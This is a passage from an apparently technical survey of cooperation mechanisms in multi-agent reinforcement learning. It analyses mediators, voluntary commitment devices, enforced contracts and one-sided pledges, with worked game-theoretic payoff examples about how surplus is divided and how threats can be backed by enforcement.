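| 3 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 | 16% | 96% |
| 25 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 | 12% | 93% |

With three agents, the naive mediator's score of 0.652 is about what two contributors out of three should produce. In the larger groups, it scored far lower than free-riding alone would explain. Each unit contributed in those groups returns 0.2 to every agent, so a coalition gains only if it has at least six members, and six contributors out of ten would score 0.6. With 16% delegating, the average coalition had fewer than two members, and a naive mediator has no reason to contribute for a coalition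 that small. Coalitions of six were most likely too rare during learning for agents to discover that delegating could benefit them.

The constrained mediator could cooperate even when some agents did not delegate. If 25 agents each delegate 93% of the time and decide independently, all of them delegate in fewer than one game in five. The mediator contributed 82% of the time, so it must usually have cooperated on behalf of coalitions that were missing a few agents. Ivanov and colleagues designed it to do this by training a plan for every possible coalition.

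### Delegating for longer

Agents may have to delegate for several steps at a time, a number Ivanov and colleagues call the commitment window. Delegating must benefit the agent at every step if the window is 1, but only in total if it covers the whole game, which gives the mediator more policies to choose from.

They tested this in a two-step game. Each step is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection gives both agents 0. Mutual cooperation gives agent 1 a payoff of -1 and agent 2 a payoff of 4 in the first step, and gives both agents 2 in the second. When agents could decide whether to delegate at each step, agent 1 almost never delegated in the first. When they had to decide once for both steps, agent 1 delegated 99% of the time, because its total payoff from mutual cooperation, -1 + 2 = 1, is better than the 0 it gets from mutual defection.

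Welfare rose as a result, but over the two steps agent 1 gained 1 while agent 2 gained 6, or 86% of the surplus. A longer window lets the mediator ask an agent for sacrifices that later gains only just offset.

In a ten-round public goods game with three agents, the length of the window mattered more than the constraints. Agents could contribute half of what they held each round, so early contributions compounded. With a one-round window, the naive mediator scored 0.145 and the constrained one 0.478. With a ten-round window, they scored 0.963 and 0.986. An agent's choice to join or stay out then lasted the whole game, so it could not move in and out of the coalition to its advantage, and the naive mediator reliably attracted all three agents.

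### What the constraints protect

The Prisoner's Dilemma with Sacrifice gives the column player, agent 2, a third action.

| Prisoner's Dilemma with Sacrifice | Cooperate | Defect | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Sacrificing agent 2 gives a welfare of 5, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation, so a naive mediator sacrifices agent 2 whenever both agents delegate. Agent 2 would then get 0, but it can get 1 by defecting on its own. In the experiment it delegated only 0.2% of the time, and both agents ended up defecting.

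The incentive-compatibility constraint requires the mediator to give agent 2 an expected payoff of at least 1. Mutual cooperation satisfies this by giving each agent 2, but the mediator can increase welfare by sometimes replacing it with a sacrifice. Each time it does so, agent 1 gains 3, agent 2 loses 2 and welfare rises by 1. The mediator therefore maximizes welfare by mixing the two outcomes equally, which leaves agent 2 just willing to delegate. Agent 2 then expects (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and agent 1 expects (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, for a welfare of 4.5.

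Agent 2 gets exactly its refusal payoff, and agent 1 takes the whole surplus of 2.5. The constraint protects agent 2 from a loss but doesn't guarantee it any of the surplus. The mediator chooses this split because it maximizes the total reward, which in this game is highest when agent 2 gets as little as it will accept. Since the mediator can't transfer reward, it can't sacrifice agent 2 every time and compensate it from agent 1's reward of 5.

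The trained mediator left agent 2 slightly better off. It chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and sacrifice 40%, both agents nearly always delegated, and welfare was about 4.35. At these frequencies, agent 2 gets about 1.2 and agent 1 about 3.2, so agent 1 still receives about 92% of the surplus. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the extra cooperation served to encourage agent 2 to delegate, which would make it a safety margin rather than a way to divide the surplus more fairly.

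They call the mediator's strategy fair in the sense that each delegating agent gets at least what it would have got alone. The term fits that minimum, but it doesn't address how the mediator divides any gains above it. A mediator that maximized the lower of the two payoffs would choose mutual cooperation every time, giving each agent 2 but lowering welfare by 0.5. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) train mediators on this objective in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but these mediators only choose which agent moves first. The split therefore depends on the objective, which someone outside the game has to choose.

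The constraints can also make training less stable. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with Ivanov and colleagues' code on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The unconstrained mediator came second to the new method. The constrained one settled on neither cooperation nor defection, possibly because the changing multipliers kept shifting its goal. Both mediators also failed in a harder grid game. Zhu and colleagues may have tuned the mediators less carefully than Ivanov and colleagues would have, but the result suggests leaving constraints out of games that do not need them.

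### Punishing those who refuse

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator that defects for a lone delegator acts in that agent's interest, since defecting is its best move anyway. A mediator can also use the agents that delegated to hurt the one that did not. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, call this a punishing mediator. It maximizes welfare if everyone delegates, but if anyone refuses, it picks the delegators' actions to make the refusers' total payoff as low as possible, even if this hurts the delegators. On a restaurant booking platform, if one customer refused to delegate, it would send everyone else to the restaurant that customer had chosen.

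Punishment greatly widens the range of outcomes that agents will accept. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved the general result in *A commitment folk theorem*. In their model, each player picks a commitment device instead of sharing one mediator. The device acts for the player and can respond to the device the other player picked. They showed that for any finite two-player game, there is a set of voluntary devices whose equilibria include every feasible, individually rational pair of payoffs. A pair is individually rational if each player gets at least its min-max payoff. This is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it plays its best response.

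In the proof, each player submits a proposed lottery over outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both propose the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. Neither player can bias the draw if the other's number is random. If the proposals differ, both fallbacks take effect. In equilibrium, each player's fallback is the strategy that holds the other to its min-max payoff, so neither player gains by proposing a different lottery.

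These equilibria include very lopsided ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the players could agree on a lottery with equal chances of two outcomes: both cooperate, or the row player defects while the column player cooperates. The row player then expects 2.5 and the column player expects 1. Since the min-max payoff is 1, the row player takes the entire surplus.

In other games they also include terms backed by threats. In the one-sided-cost game, the column player's min-max payoff is -2, because the row player can hold it to that by playing B, as in the earlier threat. Suppose both devices propose a lottery with equal chances of A/A and B/B, which gives the row player 5 and the column player -1.5. If the row player's fallback is B, the column player accepts and ends up 1.5 worse off than it would be without the devices.

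Kalai and colleagues call the devices voluntary in the sense that a player can always decline to commit, and the other player's device cannot detect which action it then takes. But that device can detect the refusal and respond to it, so the freedom to refuse does not protect an agent from a threat if the third party also carries out the response to refusal.

The theorem describes which outcomes are possible, but Kalai and colleagues note that a designer might prefer a smaller set of devices that supports only efficient or fair ones. They also extend the result to more players by letting the others coordinate to punish a player who deviates. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* later extends it to players with private information, again with a punishment for anyone who deviates.

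Punishing mediators also work poorly for agents that are still learning, because punishments that would never happen in equilibrium happen often during training. McAleer and colleagues let pairs of reinforcement learners choose, at the start of each episode of Cleanup, whether to hand all their actions to a punishing mediator. The agents never learned to use it. An agent that delegated usually did so alone, and the mediator then made it attack its partner for the whole episode, which hurt both. Average reward stayed about the same as without a mediator, but the lower of the two agents' rewards fell well below that level.

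### The Pareto Mediator

McAleer and colleagues proposed an alternative that does not punish anyone. Each agent submits an action and says whether it wants to delegate. The Pareto Mediator first works out what every delegator would get if all the submitted actions went ahead. If at least two agents have delegated, it then looks for better actions for them. Let s be the submitted actions, s' the final ones, D the set of delegators and u_i agent i's payoff. The mediator chooses s' to

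maximize the sum of u_i(s') over all i in D,

subject to u_i(s') ≥ u_i(s) for every i in D,

and s'_j = s_j for every j not in D.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if two agents both delegate and submit Defect, each has a floor of 1, and the mediator makes both cooperate instead. If one submits Cooperate and the other Defect, the defector's floor is 3, which no outcome can improve on, so the mediator leaves their actions unchanged.

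In two-player games, submitting an action and delegating is never worse than taking the same action without delegating. If the other agent does not delegate, the outcome is the same, and if it does, the mediator leaves neither agent worse off than the submitted actions would have. McAleer and colleagues also proved that any pure-strategy equilibrium in which both players delegate has at least as much welfare as any pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game.

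The floor depends on what the agents submit, which gives them a reason to submit aggressive actions. In Asymmetric Chicken, when both players delegate, the payoffs are:

| Both delegate | Submit Swerve | Submit Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Submit Swerve** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Submit Straight** | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both players submit Straight, the floor is -10 each, which almost any outcome satisfies, so the mediator picks the outcome with the highest welfare, in which the row player swerves. Submitting Straight is now safe, because a player loses nothing if the other does the same and may gain if the other submits Swerve. Both should therefore submit Straight, which would have made them crash without the mediator, and they end up at the better equilibrium, with a welfare of 3.

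The mediator helps a player only if the other player delegates too. If the column player submits Straight without delegating, a row player that submitted Straight gets -10. The mediator guarantees that nobody does worse than under the submitted actions, but the row player can still end up worse off than without a mediator. It gets 1, where it could have had 2 in its preferred equilibrium. If it could convince the column player that it would go straight and would not delegate, the column player would have to swerve.

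The difference could matter a lot if the mediator used lotteries. In the one-sided-cost game, suppose both players delegate, the column player submits A and the row player submits B. Each player's floor is then -2. If the mediator must choose a single outcome, it picks A/A and both get 0. If it could randomize, it would play B/B two thirds of the time and A/A otherwise, since this raises welfare to 4.67 and still gives the column player -2. The row player would have lowered the column player's floor by submitting a harmful action that it never had to carry out. Setting the floor at what agents would get without a mediator would prevent this, but someone would have to work out that payoff first.

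McAleer and colleagues tested the Pareto Mediator in two-player games with two actions each and random payoffs, where the punishing mediator did just as well. As they added players or actions, the punishing mediator did worse than the Pareto Mediator, and few agents delegated to the punishing mediator in games with many actions. In a matching game, where two agents earn a reward only if they choose each other, the Pareto Mediator's lead grew with the number of agents.

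Their restaurant simulation used Yelp ratings for 300 restaurants, each with room for 1 to 10 customers. When the ratings matched what customers wanted, the Pareto Mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned every customer to a restaurant. When private tastes the platform could not see mattered more, the mediator did much better. The planner kept sending people to restaurants they disliked, whereas customers who knew better could decline to delegate to the mediator.

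In Cleanup, agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator in every episode, and both the average reward and the lower of the two rewards rose well above their levels without a mediator. However, this version of the mediator used a joint policy trained to maximize the two agents' total reward instead of solving the optimization problem above, so it did not guarantee either agent its floor. The worse-off agent's gain is encouraging, but it may not hold for other policies or games.

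The guarantee for delegators also weakens with more than two players, as the public goods game shows. Suppose all three agents submit "keep", and two of them delegate. The Pareto Mediator contributes for both, because each then gets 1/3 instead of 0. The third agent gets 4/3 by staying out and would get 1 by joining. The naive mediator produces the same outcome. Because the Pareto Mediator is designed never to make refusal less attractive, it has no way to stop free-riders.

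### Is discouraging free-riders a form of punishment?

The encouragement constraint makes refusal less attractive by putting a negative weight on outsiders' rewards. Ivanov and colleagues deny that this punishes outsiders, explaining that insiders merely cooperate less often when the coalition is incomplete. Later in the paper, though, they say the learned policy "punishes free-riding".

Both descriptions fit the three-player game. A mediator that was not meant to persuade anyone to join would always contribute for a coalition of two, giving the outsider 4/3. Contributing with probability 0.75 lowers each insider's payoff by 1/12, and its only purpose is to reduce the outsider's payoff to 1. The mediator deliberately makes refusal worse, and the outsider joins because of this, so the term is threat-backed on a strict reading of this report's definition. However, the outsider would get 0 with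 no mediator, so it is still better off with a payoff of 1. It would be odd to call this extortion, because the coalition is withholding part of a benefit that it created, much as a tit-for-tat player withholds cooperation, and it asks for an equal contribution in return.

In every game that Ivanov and colleagues tested, refusing to delegate could not leave an agent worse off than having no mediator, because agents without a mediator already get the least that the others can impose on them. The formula itself does not guarantee this. In the one-sided-cost game, a naive mediator plays B/B when both delegate, which gives the column player -3. The column player gets 0 by refusing, so the column player's weight μ rises. Suppose the mediator then acts for the row player alone while the column player plays A. If the mediator plays A, its weighted reward is 0. If it plays B, both agents get -2,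 and its weighted reward is -2 + 2μ. Once μ exceeds 1, the mediator prefers B and harms its own client in order to harm the agent that refused.

Ivanov and colleagues expected the encouragement constraint to make no difference in two-player games, because a mediator acting for one agent never benefits the other. In this case, the constraint would make a mediator meant to be benevolent threaten agents that refuse to delegate. A designer could prevent this by first training the agents without a mediator, then forbidding the mediator from pushing an agent that refuses below the payoff it got in that training. This rule would still have allowed the probability of 0.75 in the public goods game, since an agent that doesn't delegate gets 1 there, well above the 0 it would get without a mediator.

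Zhu and colleagues' own method keeps to this limit with a simpler rule. Each agent proposes an action for itself, then all of them see the joint proposal and decide whether to commit. The proposal binds them only if everyone commits. Otherwise they all act independently, as they would have without the proposal. In the three-player public goods game, an agent that refuses a plan for everyone to contribute gets 0 instead of the 4/3 it would get by free-riding, so nobody has to punish it.

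Zhu and colleagues found that more than 99% of joint proposals won unanimous agreement in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. This held with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents, even though a single refusal cancels the plan and larger groups have more agents who could refuse. To get this result, they added a training term that penalizes an agent for making proposals that leave any other agent worse off than acting independently. Purely selfish proposers might do less well. Like a mediator, the unanimity rule also offers no way to compensate an agent that loses more by cooperating than it gains.

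## Contracts that an outside enforcer carries out

A formal contract can compensate an agent that would otherwise lose by cooperating. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought this idea from economics to reinforcement learning by adding a round of negotiation to a Markov game.

One agent, the proposer, offers a contract, which each of the others accepts or rejects. If any of them rejects it, everyone plays the original game. If they all accept, the agents still choose their own actions, but the contract changes their rewards.

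In symbols, a contract is a rule θ that gives each agent i a transfer θ_i(s, a), where s is the state of the game and a is the agents' joint action. Agent i's reward changes from r_i(s, a) to

r_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a), where the transfers θ_i(s, a) add up to zero across all agents.

An agent receives money when its transfer is positive and pays when it is negative. The transfers sum to zero, so social welfare depends only on the agents' actions.

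### A fine for defecting

Christoffersen and colleagues introduce the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are each 3 lower than the ones used here. Under the contract, an agent that defects pays 1.5 to the other agent.

| Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 1.5 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the fines cancel. If its partner cooperates, an agent now gets 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better by 0.5 whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

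With a fine of f, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is f - 1, so any fine above 1 makes cooperating the better choice. An independent learner that follows the gradient of its own payoff will then raise its probability of cooperating at every step. Unlike an agent using LIO, it doesn't need to work out how its payments affect its partner's learning. Once both agents cooperate, neither pays anything, but the prospect of the fine still keeps them cooperating.

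### Why every equilibrium maximizes welfare

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that enforced contracts also work outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any fully observable Markov game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts achieves the highest possible social welfare, provided the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. Gifting has no comparable guarantee, and Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices support bad equilibria as well as good ones.

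The proof depends on what the proposer can get for itself. Let W be the highest total return that the agents could achieve together, and let v_i be agent i's refusal payoff, which is what it expects in the original game if the contract fails. Agent 1 is the proposer. Every other agent will reject a contract that gives it less than v_i, so agent 1 can get at most

W - (v_2 + v_3 + ... + v_n).

The proposer can also get as close to this bound as it likes. It picks a joint policy that achieves W and writes a contract that fines any agent that departs from that policy. The fine must exceed anything the agent could gain by departing. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and R per step and the agents discount future rewards by a factor γ per step, no agent can collect more than R/(1 - γ) from the game, so any larger fine is enough. The proposer then adds a signing payment, a fixed transfer due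 on acceptance, which leaves each of the others slightly more than its refusal payoff. They all accept, and the proposer keeps the rest.

In equilibrium, the proposer must get at least the bound, since otherwise it would gain by switching to such a contract. If the proposer gets the full bound and every other agent gets at least v_i, their payoffs must add up to W. The proposer maximizes welfare out of self-interest, because it keeps whatever is left after paying the others.

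These contracts rely heavily on the enforcer being able to observe departures from the agreed policy and collect every fine. They also rely on agents valuing transferred reward exactly as they value reward from the game. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, where the training program adds a number to each agent's reward, but Zhu and colleagues object that altering agents' incentives directly may not be feasible in practice.

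The proposer must also know what the others would accept. Suppose the row player in the one-sided-cost game doesn't know whether B/B costs the column player 3 or 6, and thinks the lower cost has probability 0.7. If it offers 6, the column player always accepts and the row player keeps 4. If it offers 3, it keeps 7 when the cost is low and gets nothing when the cost is high, for an average of 4.9. It therefore offers 3, and three times in ten the agents miss a deal that would have raised their combined payoff by 4. This problem doesn't arise under full observability, where every agent sees the whole state of the game.

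Refusal payoffs can be uncertain when the original game has several equilibria. In Asymmetric Chicken, welfare is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves. If both players expect a rejection to lead to that equilibrium, the column player's refusal payoff is 2, so a row player that proposes can keep only 1. If they expect the column player to swerve after a rejection, its refusal payoff is 0 and the row player can keep all 3. Welfare is the same in both cases, but its division depends on what the players expect without a deal.

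These expectations must not depend on which contract the column player rejected. Suppose that when the row player offers no real contract, the column player swerves and the row player gets 2. Suppose also that if the column player rejected a real contract, the row player would swerve. The column player would then accept only a contract that gave it at least 2, which would leave the row player at most 1, so the row player offers no real contract and the outcome stays inefficient. Agents that remember rejected offers could get stuck this way, but this cannot happen when agents' policies depend only on the current state, because every rejection leads to the same state.

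With three or more agents, a contract can also fail if everyone votes at once. If two agents expect each other to reject it, neither can save it by accepting, so both rejecting is an equilibrium however good the terms are. The argument works if agents vote in turn, or if each votes as though its own vote is decisive.

### Who gets the surplus

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W is 4 and each agent's refusal payoff is 1, so the proposer can get up to 3. The plain fine gives it only 2. To get the rest, it adds a signing payment of 1 from the other agent. With the row player as the proposer, the game becomes:

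| Fine of 1.5 and signing payment of 1 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |

The signing payment doesn't affect which action is better for either agent, because it is settled before they move. Both agents cooperate, and the proposer gets 3 while the other agent gets 1, the same as it would have got by refusing. The proposer therefore takes the whole surplus of 2 in a single round, whereas the extortioners' share in the repeated game approaches the whole surplus only as the gain from cooperating shrinks to zero.

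The proposer also takes the whole surplus in the one-sided-cost game. If the row player writes the contract, it pays the column player 3 for playing B and keeps 7. If the column player writes it, it can charge 10 for playing B, which gives it 7 and leaves the row player with 0. The roles in the game and the refusal payoffs are the same in both cases, so who gets the surplus depends only on who makes the offer.

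Contracts can also reach outcomes that a mediator cannot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Sacrifice, a mediator could achieve a welfare of only 4.5 because it could not compensate agent 2. Under a contract, agent 2 can sacrifice every time and receive 1 from agent 1, and it pays a fine if it does anything else. Welfare rises to 5, but agent 2 still gets only 1, while agent 1 gets 4, including all of the extra welfare. If agent 2 proposed the contract instead, it would get 4 and agent 1 would get 1.

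The right to refuse therefore guarantees only that a contract cannot leave an agent worse off than it expected to be without one, which rules out terms that the proposer could impose only by force. It gives the agent no claim on the gains, so the equilibrium split is the most lopsided one possible. An agent that expects further offers may still gain by turning down a bad split, as in the repeated game, but the theorem does not cover that kind of bargaining.

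### Offers made after play has begun

The guarantee is based on comparing a contract with refusal at the time of the offer. In the basic setup, this comparison is hard to manipulate because a single agent makes the offer before anyone has acted. Christoffersen and colleagues show by example that the outcome can be inefficient when several agents may propose contracts. An agent that expects another to make the offer may first move the game to a state where it would get more by refusing, even if this is wasteful.

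For example, suppose X and Y can earn 4 together under a contract or 1 each without one, and Y will make the offer. X expects to get 1 and Y expects 3. But before the offer arrives, X can spend 0.5 on something that raises its payoff from refusing to 2, such as fencing off some apples for itself. Y must now offer X 2, so X ends up with 1.5 after its expense, and Y gets 2. Total welfare falls from 4 to 3.5 because the spending only improves X's bargaining position.

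The waste occurs because X acts before the two can sign a contract. If they could sign one first, Y would pay X a little over 0.5 to leave the apples alone. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which people invest badly because they expect to bargain later over the results.

The proposer can also lower the other agent's payoff from refusing, which matters more for extortion. Suppose Y can spend 0.5 to lower X's refusal payoff from 1 to 0 before making its offer. X will then accept a contract that gives it nothing, and Y gets 3.5 instead of 3. X can still veto the contract and is no worse off signing than refusing, but it has lost 1 because Y deliberately damaged its alternative. The contract term is threat-backed by the definition used here, even though Y may never have made a threat. In Cleanup, for example, an agent could let waste build up, or freeze its partner with the tagging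 beam, and then offer a contract once the partner's alternative is worse.

An enforcer could avoid both problems by holding negotiations before play starts, or by measuring what each agent would get by refusing a contract from the starting state rather than the current one. The first option is awkward when agents join late or circumstances change. Neither option helps if an agent can commit to paying or punishing others without anyone's consent, because that commitment changes the payoffs from refusing before any contract is proposed.

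### Limits on transfers

Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not favor a fair division. They think a fairer division requires restricting the transfers that contracts may contain, which may reduce welfare. The theorem requires fines large enough to deter any departure and signing payments flexible enough to transfer the whole surplus, so any restriction weakens at least one of them.

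*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, extends the theory to contract spaces that are not rich enough for the original theorem, and to games where agents see only part of the state. It shows that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare in these cases too. A designer who narrows the space can therefore expect to give up some welfare in exchange for contracts that are easier to explore during learning.

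When signing payments are unrestricted, adding more contracts can only help, because the proposer gets the total return minus a fixed amount for the others and so always picks the contract with the highest total. If the menu also fixes the split, adding contracts can lower welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Sacrifice, suppose the only permitted contract has agent 2 sacrifice and splits the total of 5 equally. Agent 1 proposes it and both get 2.5. Now suppose the designer also permits a contract under which both cooperate and agent 2 pays a fee of 0.9 to agent 1. Agent 1 will propose this one instead because it gets 2.9, and agent 2 will accept 1.1 because it gets only 1 if it refuses. Welfare falls from 5 to 4.

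How much a fairness limit reduces the surplus depends on how the limit works. If a rule entitled each agent to its refusal payoff plus half the surplus, the proposer would still want the surplus to be as large as possible. A plain ceiling on payments does not guarantee this, because it can block the compensation that makes a deal worthwhile. To apply the sharing rule, however, someone has to calculate the surplus and every agent's refusal payoff.

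*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* mentions the Coco (cooperative-competitive) value as one candidate for a fair division in two-player games. Each player gets half of the highest possible welfare, plus or minus an adjustment for competitive strength. The adjustment is the payoff the first player could secure in a purely competitive version of the game, where it receives half the difference between the two players' original payoffs and the second player tries to minimize that amount.

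In the one-sided-cost game, the highest welfare is 7, so each player starts with 3.5. In the competitive version, every outcome except B/B is worth 0. The column player avoids B/B by playing A, so there is no adjustment and each player should get 3.5. To reach that split, the row player pays the column player 6.5 at B/B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2, the same as under the plain fine.

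The adjustment makes the Coco value an odd standard for preventing extortion. Suppose the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also impose a fine that lowers its own payoff by 1 and its partner's by 2. In the competitive version, both defect and the row player imposes the fine, which puts it ahead by 1. The adjustment is half of that lead, so the Coco value is now 2.5 for the row player and 1.5 for the column player. The row player gets more because it could hurt its partner more than itself, although it never has to do so. An enforcer that used this division would prevent the most lopsided contracts, but its terms would also reward a player for being able to threaten the other.

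### Training agents to negotiate

The theorem describes agents that already know how to play under every contract. When agents are still learning, a contract does nothing useful until they have learned to respond to it, and equilibrium analysis does not account for this.

Take the fine of 1.5, and suppose agents i and j currently defect with probabilities p_i and p_j. Agent i pays 1.5 when it defects and receives 1.5 when j does, so signing costs it

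1.5(p_i - p_j)

on average, before either agent adapts. If both defect equally often, signing makes no difference to either of them, and neither learns anything about how to vote. If one defects more than the other, it loses by signing and learns to reject. Its veto then cancels the contract, so neither agent gets the experience of playing under the fine that would have taught it to cooperate.

Christoffersen and colleagues solve this by training in two phases, with a method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the agents don't negotiate. The training program applies randomly drawn contracts, and the agents learn how to act under each one. Every contract gives an agent a different reward to maximize, so the agent learns many objectives at once. It takes the contract's terms as an input alongside the state of the game.

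In the second phase, the agents keep these policies and learn only to propose and vote. An agent can now learn what a contract is worth because everyone's behavior under it is fixed. When a proposer tries the fine of 1.5, both agents cooperate, and the other agent's vote reflects the payoff from cooperating.

Agents cannot refuse contracts during the first phase. This works when one laboratory trains all the agents in a simulator, but it would be harder to arrange among agents with different owners, because the owners might not agree to have randomly chosen contracts imposed for practice. The agents could each train with simulated partners instead, but their predictions would then be only as good as the simulation.

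### What the experiments found

Christoffersen and colleagues tested MOCA with groups of two, four and eight agents. They used two single-move games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, and three games that unfold over time: Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge. Emergency Merge is a traffic simulation in which cars share a merging road with an emergency vehicle. Each driver wants to get through quickly, but the group is better off letting the emergency vehicle pass.

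For each game, the researchers chose a family of contracts suited to its dilemma. In Harvest, an agent pays the others when it takes apples from a patch where few remain. In Cleanup, the others pay an agent for removing waste. The agents decide the size of the payment, but they do not have to discover which behavior should trigger it.

The comparison methods were separate training, in which each agent maximizes its own reward; gifting; and joint training, in which a single controller chooses everyone's actions to maximize the total reward. Joint training has no conflict of interest to overcome, but it may not perform best in practice because the number of action combinations it must search grows very quickly. If eight agents have eight actions each, the controller must choose among almost 17 million combinations at every step, whereas agents with contracts each choose among eight actions.

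Agents generally reached much better collective outcomes with contracts than with separate training or gifting. The comparison with gifting is more informative because gifting also transfers reward between agents, but lets each agent stop giving.

MOCA's results were less impressive in the public goods game and in Harvest with two agents. The Harvest result may reflect the small number of agents rather than a weakness in the method. Two agents strip an orchard more slowly than eight, so a contract has less overharvesting to prevent, but the agents still have to learn to play under many different contracts. This explanation doesn't apply to the public goods game, where free-riding is a problem for any number of players.

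These experiments test the part of the theory about welfare. Total reward shows whether agents found a good contract but not who gained from it. A high total is as consistent with an equal split as with the proposer taking everything, which the theory predicts whenever the contract space includes free signing payments.

### Learning the terms themselves

When researchers design the possible contracts by hand, it is unclear how much of the success comes from the agents and how much from the researchers' choice of what agents can pay for. Zhu and colleagues compared their own method with MOCA, using MOCA's published code and giving each agent a learnable payment but no contract space designed for the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the MOCA agents settled on mutual defection after a few rounds of training, no better than agents without contracts. They also failed to cooperate in Zhu and colleagues'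 grid game, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a line and each step forward raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma to the missing contract space and rules. A little arithmetic supports them. If the family consists of fines for defecting between 0 and 3, any fine above 1 works, so two thirds of the contracts make cooperation the better choice. Now let the contract specify a separate transfer for each of the game's four outcomes, anywhere from 3 in one direction to 3 in the other. Cooperation is the better choice for both agents, whatever the other does, only if

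- the transfer from row to column after the row player alone defects exceeds the transfers after mutual cooperation and mutual defection by more than 1, and
- both of those exceed the transfer after the column player alone defects by more than 1.

About 1.6% of contracts drawn at random meet these conditions. The game has only one state and two actions, and the share would presumably be far smaller in a game like Cleanup. The theorem requires a rich contract space, but most contracts in such a space are useless. Haupt and colleagues describe this trade-off, and it gives whoever designs the contract space much influence over the result.

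Transfers still have an advantage over agreements on actions alone, which Zhu and colleagues' method uses. In another of their test games, one outcome gives one player 2 and the other −1, while both get 0 if they choose the same action. A contract could settle this in a single round by having the winner pay the other player 1.5, which leaves each with 0.5. Without transfers, no agreement about one round benefits both. Their agents needed commitments that covered several rounds, and then learned to take turns winning. Taking turns works only when the roles can be reversed and the game lasts long enough for each player to have a turn.

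In another line of work, a separate learner, usually called the principal, finds the contract terms. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the simplest case, with one principal and one agent. The agent learns how to act in a changing environment, and the principal learns a series of contracts that pay the agent according to observable outcomes. Earlier research on learning contracts had mostly dealt with a single round or made strong assumptions about what the agent could do. Because the principal pays for results it wants, it corresponds to a proposer rather than a neutral enforcer.

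Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let a principal set terms for a whole group in Cleanup. The group starts with five harvesters. The principal may recruit up to five cleaners and sets a tax that moves a fraction of the harvesters' rewards to the cleaners. It looks for the terms that produce the best result for the system while leaving no harvester worse off than before and giving each cleaner an expected return of at least zero.

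Testing a contract requires training a new set of agents under it, which is slow and gives noisy results. Molina Concha and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimization. A statistical model predicts from the results so far how untested contracts would perform, and the principal uses these predictions to choose the next contract to test. In each run they tested 20 contracts, 10 of them chosen in advance to give the model initial data.

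The best contract recruited all five cleaners and set the tax at 4%. Each harvester's return rose from 30.27 without cleaners to 49.96, a gain of 19.69. The cleaners' return was 0.28. Assuming a cleaner would earn zero by refusing the contract, the cleaners received less than 2% of the surplus, even if 0.28 is the return for each cleaner rather than for all five combined.

Both conditions held, so nobody lost by taking part. The principal's objective was the performance of the whole system, so it had no stake in favoring the harvesters. But once the cleaners were willing to work, it had no reason in this search to raise the tax, and the lowest wage they would accept was close to zero. A self-interested proposer with a signing payment would have reached much the same division.

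## One-sided promises to pay, and how enforcement can make threats credible

The contracts described so far take effect only if every agent accepts them. An enforcer could also carry out one-sided pledges, which are binding promises to pay that take effect without the other agents' consent. Although a pledge can only give money to somebody else, it also changes what its maker will do, so an agent can use one to push others into outcomes they would have vetoed.

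### A pledge that never falls due

Geffner and colleagues show this with Asymmetric Chicken. Suppose that, before play, the row player pledges to pay the column player 20 if the row player swerves and the column player goes straight, which is the best outcome for the pair.

| Chicken with a pledge of 20 | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | -19, 22 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | -10, -10 |

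If the column player goes straight, the row player now loses 19 by swerving and 10 by crashing. If the column player swerves, the row player gets 2 for going straight and 0 for swerving. Going straight is therefore better for the row player in both cases. The column player can work this out, so it swerves and gets 0 rather than -10. The row player ends up with 2 instead of 1 and the column player with 0 instead of 2, so welfare falls from 3 to 2. The row player never swerves, so it never pays. Any pledge above 11 would have the same effect.

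The pledge is a promise to pay, but it works as a threat because it lets the row player commit to going straight, even though the enforcer can't control either player's move. The threat depends on the enforcer being reliable. If the enforcer collected the 20 less than 55% of the time, the expected payment would be below 11, and the row player would still prefer swerving to a crash. The enforcer favors neither side, and when the threat works, it has no payments to record.

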